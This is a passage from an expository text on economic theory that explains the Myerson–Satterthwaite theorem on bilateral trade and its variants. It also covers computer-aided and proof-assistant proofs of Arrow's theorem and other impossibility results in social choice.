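| Person 2 | 0 | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Person 3 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 70 | 60 | 50 |

They build the library. Without person 1, the other two would have chosen the pool, which they value at 60 in total. They value the library at 50, so person 1 pays 10 and has a net gain of 20 − 10 = 10. Person 1 would rather have the park and could get it by claiming to value it at 65. But the other two value the park at 10, so person 1 would then pay 50 and gain nothing.

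To see why lying never helps, write the payment as hᵢ minus the total value that the others report for the chosen alternative x. Here hᵢ is an amount that depends only on the others' reports. Person i ends up with

vᵢ(x) + (the others' reported value for x) − hᵢ.

Person i cannot affect hᵢ, so they want the mechanism to choose the x that maximizes the sum of the first two terms. It chooses this x if they are honest.

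Groves mechanisms fall outside the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because they restrict preferences. Each result includes payments as well as an alternative, and everyone prefers to pay less, so some rankings of results cannot occur. In 1979 Kevin Roberts proved that the choice of alternatives is still quite limited. If people may attach any values to three or more alternatives, and each alternative can win, a strategyproof rule with payments must maximize a weighted total of those values, possibly with a fixed bonus for some alternatives. Giving all the weight to one person makes that person a dictator, but the weights can also be equal.

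Using money as the measure gives more influence to people who can afford to pay more. It also assumes that what someone would pay for a library doesn't depend on how much money they have left, which is reasonable for small sums but not for large ones.

If the neighbours split their total payment of 50 equally among themselves, person 3 could gain by lying. If person 3 claimed to value the pool at 49 instead of 40, the library would still win, but person 1's payment would rise from 10 to 19, and person 3 would receive a third of the extra 9. To keep everyone honest, the money has to go to someone outside the group. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that if people may have any values, no choice of the amounts hᵢ makes the payments always add up to zero.

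## The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem on trade between two parties

In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed that the payments can balance if honesty only has to be a Bayesian equilibrium. But under their mechanisms, some people may expect to lose by taking part. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that if people can refuse to take part, no mechanism with balanced payments can guarantee that even two people will trade a single object whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

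*The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* (Gresik and Satterthwaite, 1989) illustrates the difficulty with a seller who values an object at $48 and a buyer who values it at $52. If both values are common knowledge, a mediator can propose $50 and both will accept. Now suppose each knows only their own value. The buyer thinks the seller's value could be anything from $25 to $55, and may hold out for less than $50. The seller thinks the buyer's value could be anything from $45 to $75, and may hold out for more than $50. If both hold out, they miss a sale that would have benefited each of them.

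### The model and the four requirements

The object is worth s to the seller, who owns it, and b to the buyer. Each knows their own value but not the other's. The seller's value lies between s₀ and s₁, and the buyer's between b₀ and b₁. The two values are independent, and each has positive density throughout its interval, so every part of the interval has some chance of containing it. Both parties know both distributions and are risk neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain in money. The intervals overlap, so nobody can tell in advance whether the object should change hands.

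The theorem concerns four requirements:

- *Efficiency*: the object changes hands exactly when b is greater than s.
- *Truthfulness*: honest reporting is a Bayesian equilibrium.
- *Voluntary participation*: whatever their value, neither party expects to lose by taking part. They judge this knowing their own value but not the other's.
- *No subsidy*: the seller receives no more than the buyer pays, at least on average.

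By the revelation principle, it is enough to consider direct mechanisms, in which the parties simply report their values. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that **if the two intervals overlap, no mechanism meets all four requirements.**

Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2018) point out in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* that any three of them are compatible. Suppose both values are uniform on [0, 1], so all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

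A fixed price of 1/2, which either party may refuse, violates only efficiency. If s is 0.6 and b is 0.9, the seller refuses and a worthwhile sale falls through.

A mechanism that trades whenever the reported b exceeds the reported s, at a price halfway between them, violates only truthfulness. The buyer can lower the price by understating b, and the seller can raise it by overstating s.

If the buyer instead pays s and the seller receives b, neither can influence their own price, so both are honest. But someone else has to supply the difference, b − s.

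In the last case, only voluntary participation fails. The object goes to whoever reports the higher value, and whether or not it changes hands, the buyer pays the seller 1/4 + (b² − s²)/2. (If this is negative, the seller pays the buyer.) A buyer with value b who reports r gets the object with probability r and pays r²/2 + 1/12 on average. Their expected gain, br − r²/2 − 1/12, is largest when r = b, so it is best to report honestly. But an honest buyer then expects to gain b²/2 − 1/12, which is a loss if b is below about 0.41. Sellers with values above about 0.59 also expect to lose. Participation fails only because the parties already know their values. Before learning them, each would expect to gain 1/12 and would willingly take part.

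### Information rents

The proof calculates how much each party must gain from a mechanism to have a reason to report their value honestly. Suppose a mechanism is efficient and truthful. Let F(t) be the probability that the seller's value s is below t, and G(t) the probability that the buyer's value is below t. Let U(b) be the expected gain of an honest buyer with value b. This buyer gets the object when s is below b, which has probability F(b).

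Consider another buyer, with a higher value b′. By reporting b, they would have the same chance of getting the object and the same expected payment as an honest buyer with value b, but the object is worth b′ − b more to them. They would therefore expect to gain U(b) + (b′ − b)F(b), and honesty has to be at least as good. Likewise, a buyer with value b must not gain by reporting b′. Together these conditions give

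(b′ − b)F(b) ≤ U(b′) − U(b) ≤ (b′ − b)F(b′).

As b′ approaches b, the two bounds converge, so U rises at the rate F(b). This rate doesn't depend on the payments. Truthfulness therefore determines the buyer's expected gain at every value up to one constant, the gain of a buyer with the lowest value, b₀. Likewise, the seller's expected gain falls at the rate 1 − G(s) as s rises, and the constant is the gain of a seller with the highest value, s₁. Economists call these gains *information rents*, because people earn them by having private information that they could misreport.

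One mechanism shows how large the rents are. When b exceeds s, the object changes hands. The buyer pays the lowest value they could have reported and still bought it, which is the larger of s and b₀. The seller receives the highest value they could have reported and still sold it, which is the smaller of b and s₁. This is a Groves mechanism, so both report honestly. A buyer with value b₀ pays b₀ whenever they buy, so they gain nothing. A seller with value s₁ gains nothing either. Both constants are therefore zero, the lowest that voluntary participation allows. Any other efficient, truthful mechanism with voluntary participation must give every buyer and every seller at least as much.

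But this mechanism loses money. On each sale, the seller receives more than the buyer pays by the length of whatever part of the range from s to b lies between b₀ and s₁. The probability that a given amount t falls between s and b is F(t)(1 − G(t)), so the average loss is

∫ F(t)(1 − G(t)) dt, taken from b₀ to s₁.

This subsidy is positive because the intervals overlap and the densities are positive. The parties' gains can come only from the trade itself or from an outsider. All efficient mechanisms produce the same gains from trade, and none that meets the other two conditions can give the parties less than this mechanism does. So any mechanism that meets all three conditions needs a subsidy at least this large, which proves the theorem.

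If both values can fall anywhere in the same interval, the buyer pays s and the seller receives b. Each gains b − s, the entire benefit of the trade, so the mechanism pays out b − s more than it collects.

### The uniform case

When both values are uniform on [0, 1], F(t) and G(t) both equal t. A buyer with value b must expect to gain at least b²/2, and a seller with value s at least (1 − s)²/2. These minimum gains average 1/6 each, so the parties must together receive at least 1/3 on average. Efficient trade produces an average gain of only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply at least the other 1/6.

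Without a subsidy, some worthwhile sales cannot take place. Selling to a buyer with value b raises the rent of every buyer with a higher value, because they could have pretended to have value b. Averaged over all buyers, this adds 1 − b to the rents for each sale. By the same reasoning, sellers' rents rise by s. The total is 1 − (b − s), while the gain from the sale is b − s. To cover the rents, b − s must average at least 1/2 across the sales that take place, but it averages only 1/3 when every worthwhile sale does.

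The best mechanism drops the least valuable sales until the average difference between the buyer's and seller's values reaches 1/2. If the parties trade only when the difference is at least k, the average difference is k + (1 − k)/3, which equals 1/2 when k = 1/4. The parties then miss about 44% of the worthwhile sales, but their expected gain is still 9/64, about 84% of the 1/6 that efficient trade would produce.

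Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already studied a simple game that achieves this. Each party names a price, and they trade at the average of the two only if the buyer's is higher. In one equilibrium the seller asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2b/3 + 1/12, so they trade exactly when b exceeds s by at least 1/4. For example, if s is 0.4 and b is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result implies that no equilibrium of any other voluntary, unsubsidized bargaining game does better on average. But the game also has worse equilibria, and Gresik and Satterthwaite cite a proof that for most other distributions the game does worse than the best mechanism.

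A profit-seeking broker who controls the sale would restrict trade further. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the broker maximizes profit by offering the seller b − 1/2 and charging the buyer s + 1/2, so the parties trade only when their values differ by at least 1/2. This halves the total gain to 1/12, and the broker keeps half of that.

The best mechanism can do worse with other distributions than with the uniform one. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that it achieves at least half the gains of efficient trade for any two distributions, provided those gains are finite on average. They also found distributions for which it achieves barely more than half. Earlier work had shown only that the worst case lay between 31.7% and 73.6%.

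McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, proved that even a fixed price secures at least half the possible gains on average, if the buyer's median value is above the seller's and the price p lies between the two. A sale at p gives the buyer a gain of b − p and the seller a gain of p − s. A buyer willing to pay p has at least an even chance of meeting a willing seller, and vice versa, so on average the parties realize at least half of each gain. McAfee adds that the share lost tends to be greatest when the seller's value is likely to be high, which is also when there is least to gain from trade.

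These results make the theorem less alarming. It rules out perfect efficiency, but it is often still possible to get most of the gains from trade.

### How it differs from the voting theorems

Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem need little more than rankings. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem also needs money, probabilities and a definition of equilibrium, but it doesn't need an unrestricted domain. Both parties want more money, and each is uncertain only about one number, the value the other places on the item. The theorem applies to each pair of distributions separately, so even a designer who knows the exact probabilities and builds a mechanism for that one case cannot meet all four requirements.

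The theorem makes extra assumptions about people, but it covers every bargaining procedure, including sealed bids, mediation and haggling. McAfee cites work by Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere showing that if the parties can keep making offers, they can eventually complete every worthwhile sale. But the delay itself causes a loss, and the total loss is no smaller than it would be without the extra time.

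Gibbard's theorem on game forms covers only procedures in which everyone has a dominant strategy. Myerson and Satterthwaite also rule out procedures in which people have to work out what others are likely to do. If we require dominant strategies for trade as well, and everything the buyer pays goes to the seller, the only mechanisms left are fixed prices and lotteries over fixed prices (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026, *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*). These guarantee no particular share of the gains from trade, because for some distributions of the buyer's and seller's values even the best price captures almost none of them.

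Babaioff and colleagues also found that a mechanism that may randomize and charge the buyer more than it pays the seller can sometimes leave both parties much better off than any fixed price would, even though nobody receives the difference. Such a mechanism still does not guarantee any fixed share of the gains from efficient trade.

### Shared ownership

The rents are so large partly because one party owns the whole object, so the seller always has a reason to overstate its value and the buyer to understate it. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, considered partners who each own a share of an object, such as a divorcing couple with a house. The partners want the whole object to go to whoever values it most. If all their values come from the same distribution, this is always possible when they own equal shares and never possible when one of them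 owns everything.

Suppose two partners, whose values are uniform on [0, 1], own shares r and 1 − r. If the partner with share r has value v, the efficient rule gives them the object with probability v, so their expected payoff from taking part rises at the rate v. The value of keeping their share rises at the rate r. Taking part is therefore least attractive when v = r. A partner with this value expects to end up with their original share. They are as likely to gain from a high price as from a low one, so they have no reason to overstate or understate their value.

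Adding up the rents as before shows that an efficient division is possible exactly when r² + (1 − r)² is at most 2/3. The sum is 1 for a single owner, which is above the limit, and 1/2 for equal shares. An efficient division remains possible as long as neither partner owns more than about 79%.

Cramton and colleagues also designed a bidding game that divides the partnership efficiently whenever any mechanism can. With two equal partners, each submits a bid. The higher bidder takes the object and pays the other partner the difference between the bids. If the shares are unequal, the partner with the larger share first receives a fixed side payment.

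Their original example was a US government plan to allocate mobile-telephone licences by lottery. The winner could resell the licence, but efficient resale would be impossible because the licence would have a single owner. The applicants would do better to treat their equal chances in the lottery as equal shares and bid for the licence among themselves.

### Many traders

Adding traders doesn't generally make perfect efficiency possible, but the loss shrinks quickly because each person has less influence on the price. Gresik and Satterthwaite calculated the loss for equal numbers of buyers and sellers with uniform values, each trading at most one unit. The gap in the table is the minimum difference between the values of the last buyer and last seller to trade.

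| Buyers and sellers | Required gap | Loss under the best mechanism | Loss under a fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0.25 | 15.6% | 25.0% |
| 2 of each | 0.18 | 5.6% | 21.9% |
| 4 of each | 0.11 | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| 6 of each | 0.08 | 0.7% | 16.1% |

A fixed price improves slowly because willing buyers usually outnumber willing sellers, or the reverse, and the mechanism has to turn away some of the larger group at random. They may be the ones who would have gained most.

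The best mechanism is hard to use in practice because it depends on the distributions, but ordinary markets do well too. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, studied a market with m buyers and m sellers in which the price equates reported demand and supply. They proved that in any equilibrium, the amount by which people misreport shrinks at least in proportion to 1/m, and the resulting inefficiency in proportion to 1/m². Doubling the size of a large market should therefore cut the loss to about a quarter.

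McAfee published a mechanism in 1992 that makes honesty a dominant strategy. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how it finds the efficient set of trades and, if necessary, drops the least valuable one so that it can set prices from the excluded pair's bids. Suppose two buyers value the good at 9 and 7, and two sellers at 1 and 4. The mechanism drops the buyer at 7 and the seller at 4. The remaining buyer pays 7 and the remaining seller receives 4, so nobody has to provide a subsidy, but a trade worth 3 is lost. Losing one trade hardly matters in a large market, but with only one buyer and one seller, it would be the only trade.

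### Gaps between the possible values

The proof compares each buyer with others whose values differ only slightly, so it fails if there are gaps between the possible values. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, each equally likely. A sale is worthwhile only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and a fixed price of 2 always achieves it. *Collusion-proof and Fair Auctions* (Hagen, 2019) cites several papers showing that the impossibility does not generally hold when there are finitely many values.

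The impossibility returns if every value between 1 and 4 for the seller, and between 0 and 3 for the buyer, has even a tiny positive density. The subsidy formula then gives an amount close to 1/2, roughly the whole expected gain from trade. Yet a fixed price of 2 would still capture nearly all of that gain without a subsidy. In this case the theorem depends entirely on requiring that every worthwhile sale take place, and it would make little sense to pay so large a subsidy for the few sales that the fixed price misses.

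### Correlated values

The assumption that values are independent matters more. McAfee and Reny (1992) argue in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design* that information rents exist only because of this assumption. If values are correlated, a buyer's own value affects what they expect the seller to report, and a mechanism can use this to penalize lies.

For example, suppose a buyer with a high value thinks there is a 60% chance that the seller's value is also high, while a buyer with a low value thinks the chance is 40%. A buyer who reports a low value must accept a bet that pays 4 if the seller reports a low value and costs 6 if the seller reports a high one. A buyer who really has a low value breaks even on average, since 0.6 × 4 = 0.4 × 6. A buyer with a high value who pretends to have a low one loses 2 on average. If the buyer would gain more than that by lying, a larger bet can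 deter the lie.

With only two parties, the seller has to take the other side of this bet, which affects the seller's own incentives. McAfee and Reny nevertheless prove that trade can be efficient when the two values are related in certain ways.

The practical value of this exception is doubtful when the correlation is weak. If the two probabilities were 51% and 49%, making a lie cost the same 2 on average would require the buyer to risk 51 to win 49. Few people would accept such stakes over a small sale, and the designer would need to know their beliefs very precisely.

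### When wealth affects what people will pay

Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to people regardless of how much money they have or whether they own the object. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, assume instead that richer people will pay more for the object. In their main example, someone with money m has utility m without the object and (1 + v)m with it, where v is their private value.

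Suppose the seller has $60 and the buyer has $40. A lottery gives the object and all $100 to the seller with probability 0.6 and to the buyer with probability 0.4. The seller's expected utility is 0.6 × (1 + s) × 100 = 60(1 + s), the same as before the lottery. The buyer's rises from 40 to 40(1 + b). No alternative would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. The lottery needs no subsidy, and neither party can lie because neither is asked for any information.

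Hardly anyone would want to stake all their money like this, but Garratt and Pycia also prove a more general result. Under some further assumptions, efficient trade is possible for every initial division of the money except possibly one, provided people's utilities don't depend too much on their private information. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem is therefore a less reliable guide to the sale of a house, where wealth matters a good deal, than to the sale of a second-hand book.

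### Several units or several assets

McAfee notes that efficient trade is sometimes possible when the parties can trade any quantity of a good, as when a union sells hours of labour. But having more units can also make the best trade harder to achieve. Suppose the government fixes the price, and we want only the best trade that both parties would accept at that price. With a single unit this is easy, because the parties trade if both are willing. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim prove that with M units, where M is at least two, no mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy can guarantee more than 1/M of the gain from that trade. Picking a quantity at random and letting the parties accept or refuse it achieves the same 1/M guarantee.

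Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, studied two parties and two different assets. The assets are complements if both parties value the pair at more than the sum of its parts, and substitutes if they value it at less. Whether efficient trade is possible depends on who owns what at the start:

| | One party owns both | Each party owns one |
|---|---|---|
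| Complements | Impossible | Possible for some distributions |
| Substitutes | Possible for some distributions | Impossible |

When one party owns two complements, the assets always belong together, so the problem is the same as with a single object, but separate ownership changes this. Suppose two neighbours each own half of a building plot. Either half alone is worth at most 10 to its owner, while the whole plot is worth between 30 and 40 to each neighbour. They can auction the whole plot, with the higher bidder getting it and paying the lower bid into a pot. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy, and the pot always contains at least 30, so each neighbour can receive 15 from it. Both end up better off than if they had kept their halves, and the plot goes to whoever values it more.

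When the assets are substitutes, separate ownership doesn't help achieve efficient trade. Each party must be paid enough to give up an asset they may value highly, but the other party has less use for a second one. Cramton and colleagues, by contrast, found that balanced ownership makes efficiency possible. The results differ because the two assets here are not identical, so each party has a separate private value for each one. With two identical assets, efficient trade is possible for some distributions whenever each party starts with one, but impossible whenever one party starts with both and it is uncertain whether trade is worthwhile.

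The possibility of efficient trade is less robust when one owner holds two substitutes. Figueroa and Skreta allow the pair to be worth less than either asset alone, as it might be if patents carry maintenance fees. Keeping both is then a poor alternative, so the owner needs little persuasion to take part. If the owner could discard an unwanted patent at no cost, efficient trade would no longer be possible.

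## How a proof covers every possible rule

Arrow's theorem covers far more rules than anyone could examine. In its smallest case, with two people and three alternatives, we can count the rules and see how each condition eliminates some of them.

### Counting the smallest case

Without ties, a rule is a table with 36 rows, one for each profile. There are 6³⁶ possible tables, about 10²⁸, which is too many to test one at a time. Adding a third person would raise the number to about 10¹⁶⁸.

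Independence removes rules much faster because it links different rows. Take these two profiles:

- Person 1: A, B, C; person 2: B, C, A
- Person 1: C, A, B; person 2: C, B, A

Person 1 prefers A to B and person 2 prefers B to A in both profiles, so independence requires the same collective ranking of A and B in both. Half of all rules fail this test, regardless of their other 34 entries.

Two people's preferences between two alternatives can form four patterns, so independence leaves 2⁴ = 16 ways to decide each pair and at most 16³ = 4,096 ways to decide all three pairs. Adding weak Pareto leaves the 64 rules described earlier, and only the two dictatorships among them never produce a cycle.

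Even before we apply weak Pareto, all but 94 of the 4,096 candidates produce a cycle for some preferences. Tang and Lin (2009) found the 94 by computer in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*. Six of them return the same ranking whatever people prefer. Another 84 fix one alternative in first or last place and let people's preferences settle the order of the other two. There are six ways to fix an alternative and 14 ways to settle the other two, because two of the 16 ways to decide a pair ignore people's preferences, and 6 × 14 = 84. The last four rules copy or reverse one person's ranking.

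Weak Pareto is less restrictive because it applies to each row separately. If one person ranks A, B, C and the other ranks B, C, A, it requires only that B come above C, which three of the six rankings satisfy. Multiplying the number of permitted entries over all 36 rows gives 6¹⁸ rules. Similar counts show how many rules satisfy each of several conditions on its own:

| Condition | Rules that satisfy it |
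|---|---|
| Non-dictatorship | all but 2 of the 6³⁶ |
| Equal treatment of people | 6²¹, about 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Weak Pareto | 6¹⁸, about 10¹⁴ |
| Equal treatment of alternatives | 6⁶ = 46,656 |
| Independence | 94 |

### Searching by computer

Tang and Lin also used a computer to check that only the dictatorships satisfy both independence and weak Pareto. Their program filled in the table one entry at a time and went back whenever the entries so far broke a condition. If the first two entries conflicted, for example, it could discard all 6³⁴ ways of completing the table. The search took less than a second.

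They then repeated the check with a *SAT solver*, a program that determines whether a list of constraints on true-or-false variables can all be satisfied at once. Any rule in the smallest case can be described with 108 variables, one for each pair of alternatives in each profile. One variable might mean "society ranks A above B in profile 7". Weak Pareto fixes the values of some variables, and independence makes others equal. The ban on cycles means that A over B, B over C and C over A can't be all true or all false in the same profile. Non-dictatorship requires society's ranking to differ from each person's ranking in at least one profile.

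Tang and Lin used a more general logical language, which produced 35,973 variables and 106,354 constraints. The solver again took less than a second to show that no assignment satisfies all the constraints.

By itself, this result covers only two people and three alternatives. Endriss and Schmidtlein point out that the simple logic of SAT solvers can express any property of voting rules for fixed numbers of voters and alternatives, but cannot express a claim about every number of voters. More expressive logics make automatic reasoning harder. According to *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016), Grandi and Endriss tried to prove Arrow's theorem automatically with a first-order logic prover, but the prover failed outside minimal cases.

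### From the smallest case to all the others

Tang and Lin extended the result by hand. They showed that any rule satisfying Arrow's conditions for a larger group, or for more alternatives, could be reduced to a rule satisfying them in the smallest case.

We can remove an alternative by putting it at the bottom of every ballot, applying the rule, and deleting it from the result. The smaller rule still satisfies weak Pareto and independence, but it might have a dictator. Suppose there are at least four alternatives and removing B makes person 1 a dictator. Since person 1 is not a dictator under the full rule, there is a profile in which person 1 prefers some x to some y but society ranks y above x. If we instead remove an alternative other than B, x and y, person 1 is not a dictator, because x and y are both still there. Nobody else is a dictator either, because at least one pair without B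 remains, and person 1 decides it.

Requiring two people to always cast the same ballot effectively removes one person. Suppose there are at least three people, and merging any two of persons 1, 2 and 3 in this way creates a dictator. If the same person dictates after all three mergers, alone or as half of the merged pair, that person was already a dictator, because at least two of persons 1, 2 and 3 must agree on how to rank any two alternatives. By independence, society then ranks those alternatives as if the two had cast identical ballots, so its ranking matches the dictator's.

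If no single person dictates after all three mergers, some profile produces a cycle. For example, suppose the merged pair dictates when we merge 1 and 2, person 2 dictates when we merge 1 and 3, and person 1 dictates when we merge 2 and 3. Consider this profile:

- Person 1: C, A, B
- Person 2: A, B, C
- Person 3: A, C, B

Persons 1 and 2 both prefer A to B, so society does too. Persons 1 and 3 agree about B and C, so person 2 decides, and society ranks B above C. Persons 2 and 3 agree about A and C, so person 1 decides, and society ranks C above A. These rankings form a cycle, so at least one of the mergers doesn't create a dictator.

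A rule for a million people and fifty alternatives would therefore lead, one step at a time, to a rule that the computer has excluded. In 2000, Suzumura had already reduced Arrow's theorem to two people, but the number of alternatives was still unlimited, which left infinitely many cases. A computer could finish the proof only after Tang and Lin also reduced the alternatives to three.

They used the same method to prove Sen's theorem about Lewd and Prude, and a theorem by Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite about monotonicity. Every strategyproof voting rule is monotonic, and the proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem used this property to show that there must be a dictator. With two voters and three alternatives, there are 3³⁶ voting rules that elect a single winner, or about 10¹⁷. Only 17 of them are monotonic. Three always elect the same alternative, 12 have just two possible winners,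 and two are dictatorships.

Tang and Lin concluded that theorems which hold in small cases are very likely to hold in general. This is useful for finding conjectures, but an impossibility can be absent from small cases. Majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions when there are two alternatives, and the impossibility arises only when there are at least three.

### Searching for new impossibilities

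Geist and Endriss (2011), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, replaced the separate induction for each theorem with one general result. They studied how to extend a person's ranking of single objects to a ranking of sets, when the person will receive one object from a set but can't choose which. A voter faces this problem when an election may end in a tie.

Geist and Endriss proved in their *Preservation Theorem* that if conditions with a certain logical form conflict for some number of objects, they also conflict for every larger number. They took 20 conditions from the literature, which can be combined in about a million ways, and used a SAT solver to test the combinations for up to eight objects. They found 84 impossibility theorems, each of which fails if any of its conditions is removed or if there are fewer objects.

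The best-known of the 84 is one that Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg published in 1984. It has two conditions. *Dominance* requires that adding an object better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything in it worsens it. *Independence*, which is not Arrow's condition, requires that if one set is better than another, adding the same new object to both doesn't reverse their order. Kannai and Peleg proved that no ranking of sets satisfies both if there are six or more objects.

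The two conditions first imply that a set is exactly as good as the set containing only its best and worst members. Dominance implies that the worst member alone is worse than the whole set without its best member. If we add the best member to both, independence implies that the best and worst together are no better than the whole set. The same argument with best and worst swapped shows that they are no worse.

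Let six objects be numbered from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). Suppose {3} were better than {2, 5}. Adding 6 to both would make {3, 6} at least as good as {2, 5, 6}, and therefore {3, 4, 5, 6} at least as good as {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. But by dominance, adding 2 must improve the set. So {2, 5} is at least as good as {3}, and therefore better than {4}. Adding 1 to both makes {1, 2, 5} at least as good as {1, 4}, and therefore {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}. But by dominance, adding 5 must make the set worse, so the two conditions contradict each other.

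Some of the theorems were new. One showed that no ranking can satisfy four conditions that Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu had published in 2000 as a characterization of a particular way of ranking sets. Ritxar Arlegi corrected their result in 2003 but did not show that the conditions conflict. This theorem is probably the best evidence that automated search can find something specialists miss.

However, *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) contains a theorem whose proof needs profiles with at least 11 voters, too many for a direct search with a SAT solver. In *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) avoided a similar difficulty by describing an electorate only by the share of voters who cast each possible ballot, so that one calculation covers every number of voters. They studied committees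 that are *core-stable*, meaning that no group of voters could use its proportional share of the seats to elect a set in which every member approves of more candidates than in the committee. They found that such a committee always exists when there are up to seven candidates.

Chatterjee and Sen (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory*, doubt that these methods will help with problems that involve chance, numerical values or divisible goods, because such problems have infinitely many possibilities even in the smallest case. In the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, for example, a value can be any number in an interval and a payment can be any amount, so there is no finite table to search. The proof instead works out what truthfulness implies about the expected gains under any mechanism.

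### Proofs checked by computer

A SAT solver's result is only as reliable as the program and the translation of the conditions into constraints, and Tang and Lin's theorem also depends on an induction that people have to check. Finding a minimal set of constraints that cannot all hold can make the solver's result easier to check. If the set is small enough, it can serve as the outline of an ordinary proof.

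Another way to check a proof is to use a *proof assistant*, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules of logic. In *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, Nipkow used the proof assistant Isabelle to check two of Geanakoplos's proofs of Arrow's theorem, and then derived the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The first proof, about a page and a half long, took 350 lines in Isabelle and contained no errors.

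The other proof relied on a lemma whose published proof had a gap. The lemma compares two pairs of alternatives, each in its own profile. If each person ranks the first pair in one profile as they rank the second pair in the other, society must also rank the two pairs the same way. The published proof omitted cases in which the pairs overlap, such as A and B in one profile and B and C in the other. Noam Nisan's textbook version also omitted cases. When Nipkow asked about one of them, Nisan replied that it could not occur, but that is true only if both pairs are in the same profile.

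The lemma is still true, and Nipkow supplied the missing cases. He also showed that this proof doesn't need Geanakoplos's assumption that the number of alternatives is finite.

In 1979 the logician Richard Routley called the standard proofs of Arrow's theorem "invalid", but hardly anyone noticed. *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover* (Holliday, Norman and Pacuit, 2021) lists published claims that later turned out to be false, including Arrow's original statement of the theorem and Routley's own extension of it to infinite populations. The paper uses another proof assistant, Lean, to verify properties of a particular voting method and relationships between general conditions.

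Arrow's theorem now has several proofs in Lean. Souther (2021), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, announced one written with Benjamin Davidson, and Liang, in *A Formalization of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, gives another based on a short proof by Ning Neil Yu. These add little to our confidence in the theorem, because people had already proved it in many ways. Computer checking is more useful when the original proof depends on a search that nobody could repeat by hand, as with the impossibility of strategyproof rules for rankings. Manuel Eberl and Lederer published an Isabelle version of that work in January 2026. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes using AI to write Lean proofs for research in economics and computation, which may make such checks easier.

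A proof assistant can't check whether the formal statement expresses what we meant. A person still has to do that by reading the definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

### Two senses of "mild"

People often describe the conditions of an impossibility theorem as mild. They may mean that the conditions are hard to object to, or that they exclude few rules. Endriss and Schmidtlein give the second meaning a precise definition. The *strength* of an axiom is the share of all rules that violate it:

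strength = 1 − (number of rules that satisfy the axiom) / (number of all rules).

An axiom that every rule satisfies has strength 0. A set of axioms that no rule satisfies has a joint strength of 1. They also propose a measure of how surprising a result is:

surprise = (joint strength of the axioms) / (sum of their individual strengths).

This equals 1 if no rule violates more than one axiom. It is lower when the axioms exclude many of the same rules, because weaker axioms might then have been enough.

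Endriss and Schmidtlein calculate these values for two voters and two alternatives. Each of the four profiles can result in a win for either alternative or a tie, so there are 3⁴ = 81 rules.

| Axiom | Rules that satisfy it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of voters | 27 | 54/81 ≈ 0.67 |
| Equal treatment of alternatives | 9 | 72/81 ≈ 0.89 |
| No ties | 16 | 65/81 ≈ 0.80 |
| Positive responsiveness | 13 | 68/81 ≈ 0.84 |

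The first three axioms are incompatible because treating voters equally and alternatives equally forces a tie when the two voters disagree. The surprise of this result is 81/(54 + 72 + 65), or about 0.424.

Positive responsiveness means that if an alternative wins or ties and a voter then moves it up, it becomes the only winner. Replacing the ban on ties with this axiom gives May's theorem, which leaves majority rule as the only possible rule. The theorem's surprise is slightly lower, at 80/(54 + 72 + 68), or about 0.412.

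Under the same definitions, independence and weak Pareto both have strengths very close to 1 in the smallest case of Arrow's theorem, while non-dictatorship has a strength of almost 0, so the surprise is about 1/2. But this figure depends on how we state the theorem. If we allow the result to be a cycle and treat social ordering as a separate axiom, three axioms have strengths close to 1, and the surprise falls to about 1/3. Endriss and Schmidtlein acknowledge that strengths are usually very close to 1 when there are more than a few voters and alternatives. The surprise then depends almost entirely on the number of strong axioms, so I doubt that it is very informative in larger cases.

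A condition can seem mild and still exclude almost every rule. Arrow adopted independence almost without noticing, yet only 94 of about 10²⁸ rules satisfy it. Tang and Lin inferred that the impossibility comes mostly from independence rather than from a conflict with weak Pareto. Chatterjee and Sen agree that the count shows how powerful independence is. They think this is hard to see in the usual proof because it relies so heavily on weak Pareto, and they believe nobody could have conjectured Tang and Lin's more general result about independence without a computer.

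All 4,096 ways of deciding the three pairs satisfy independence, but only 94 always produce a collective ranking. This fits Gibbard's view that the impossibility comes from combining independence with the demand for a fixed social ranking.

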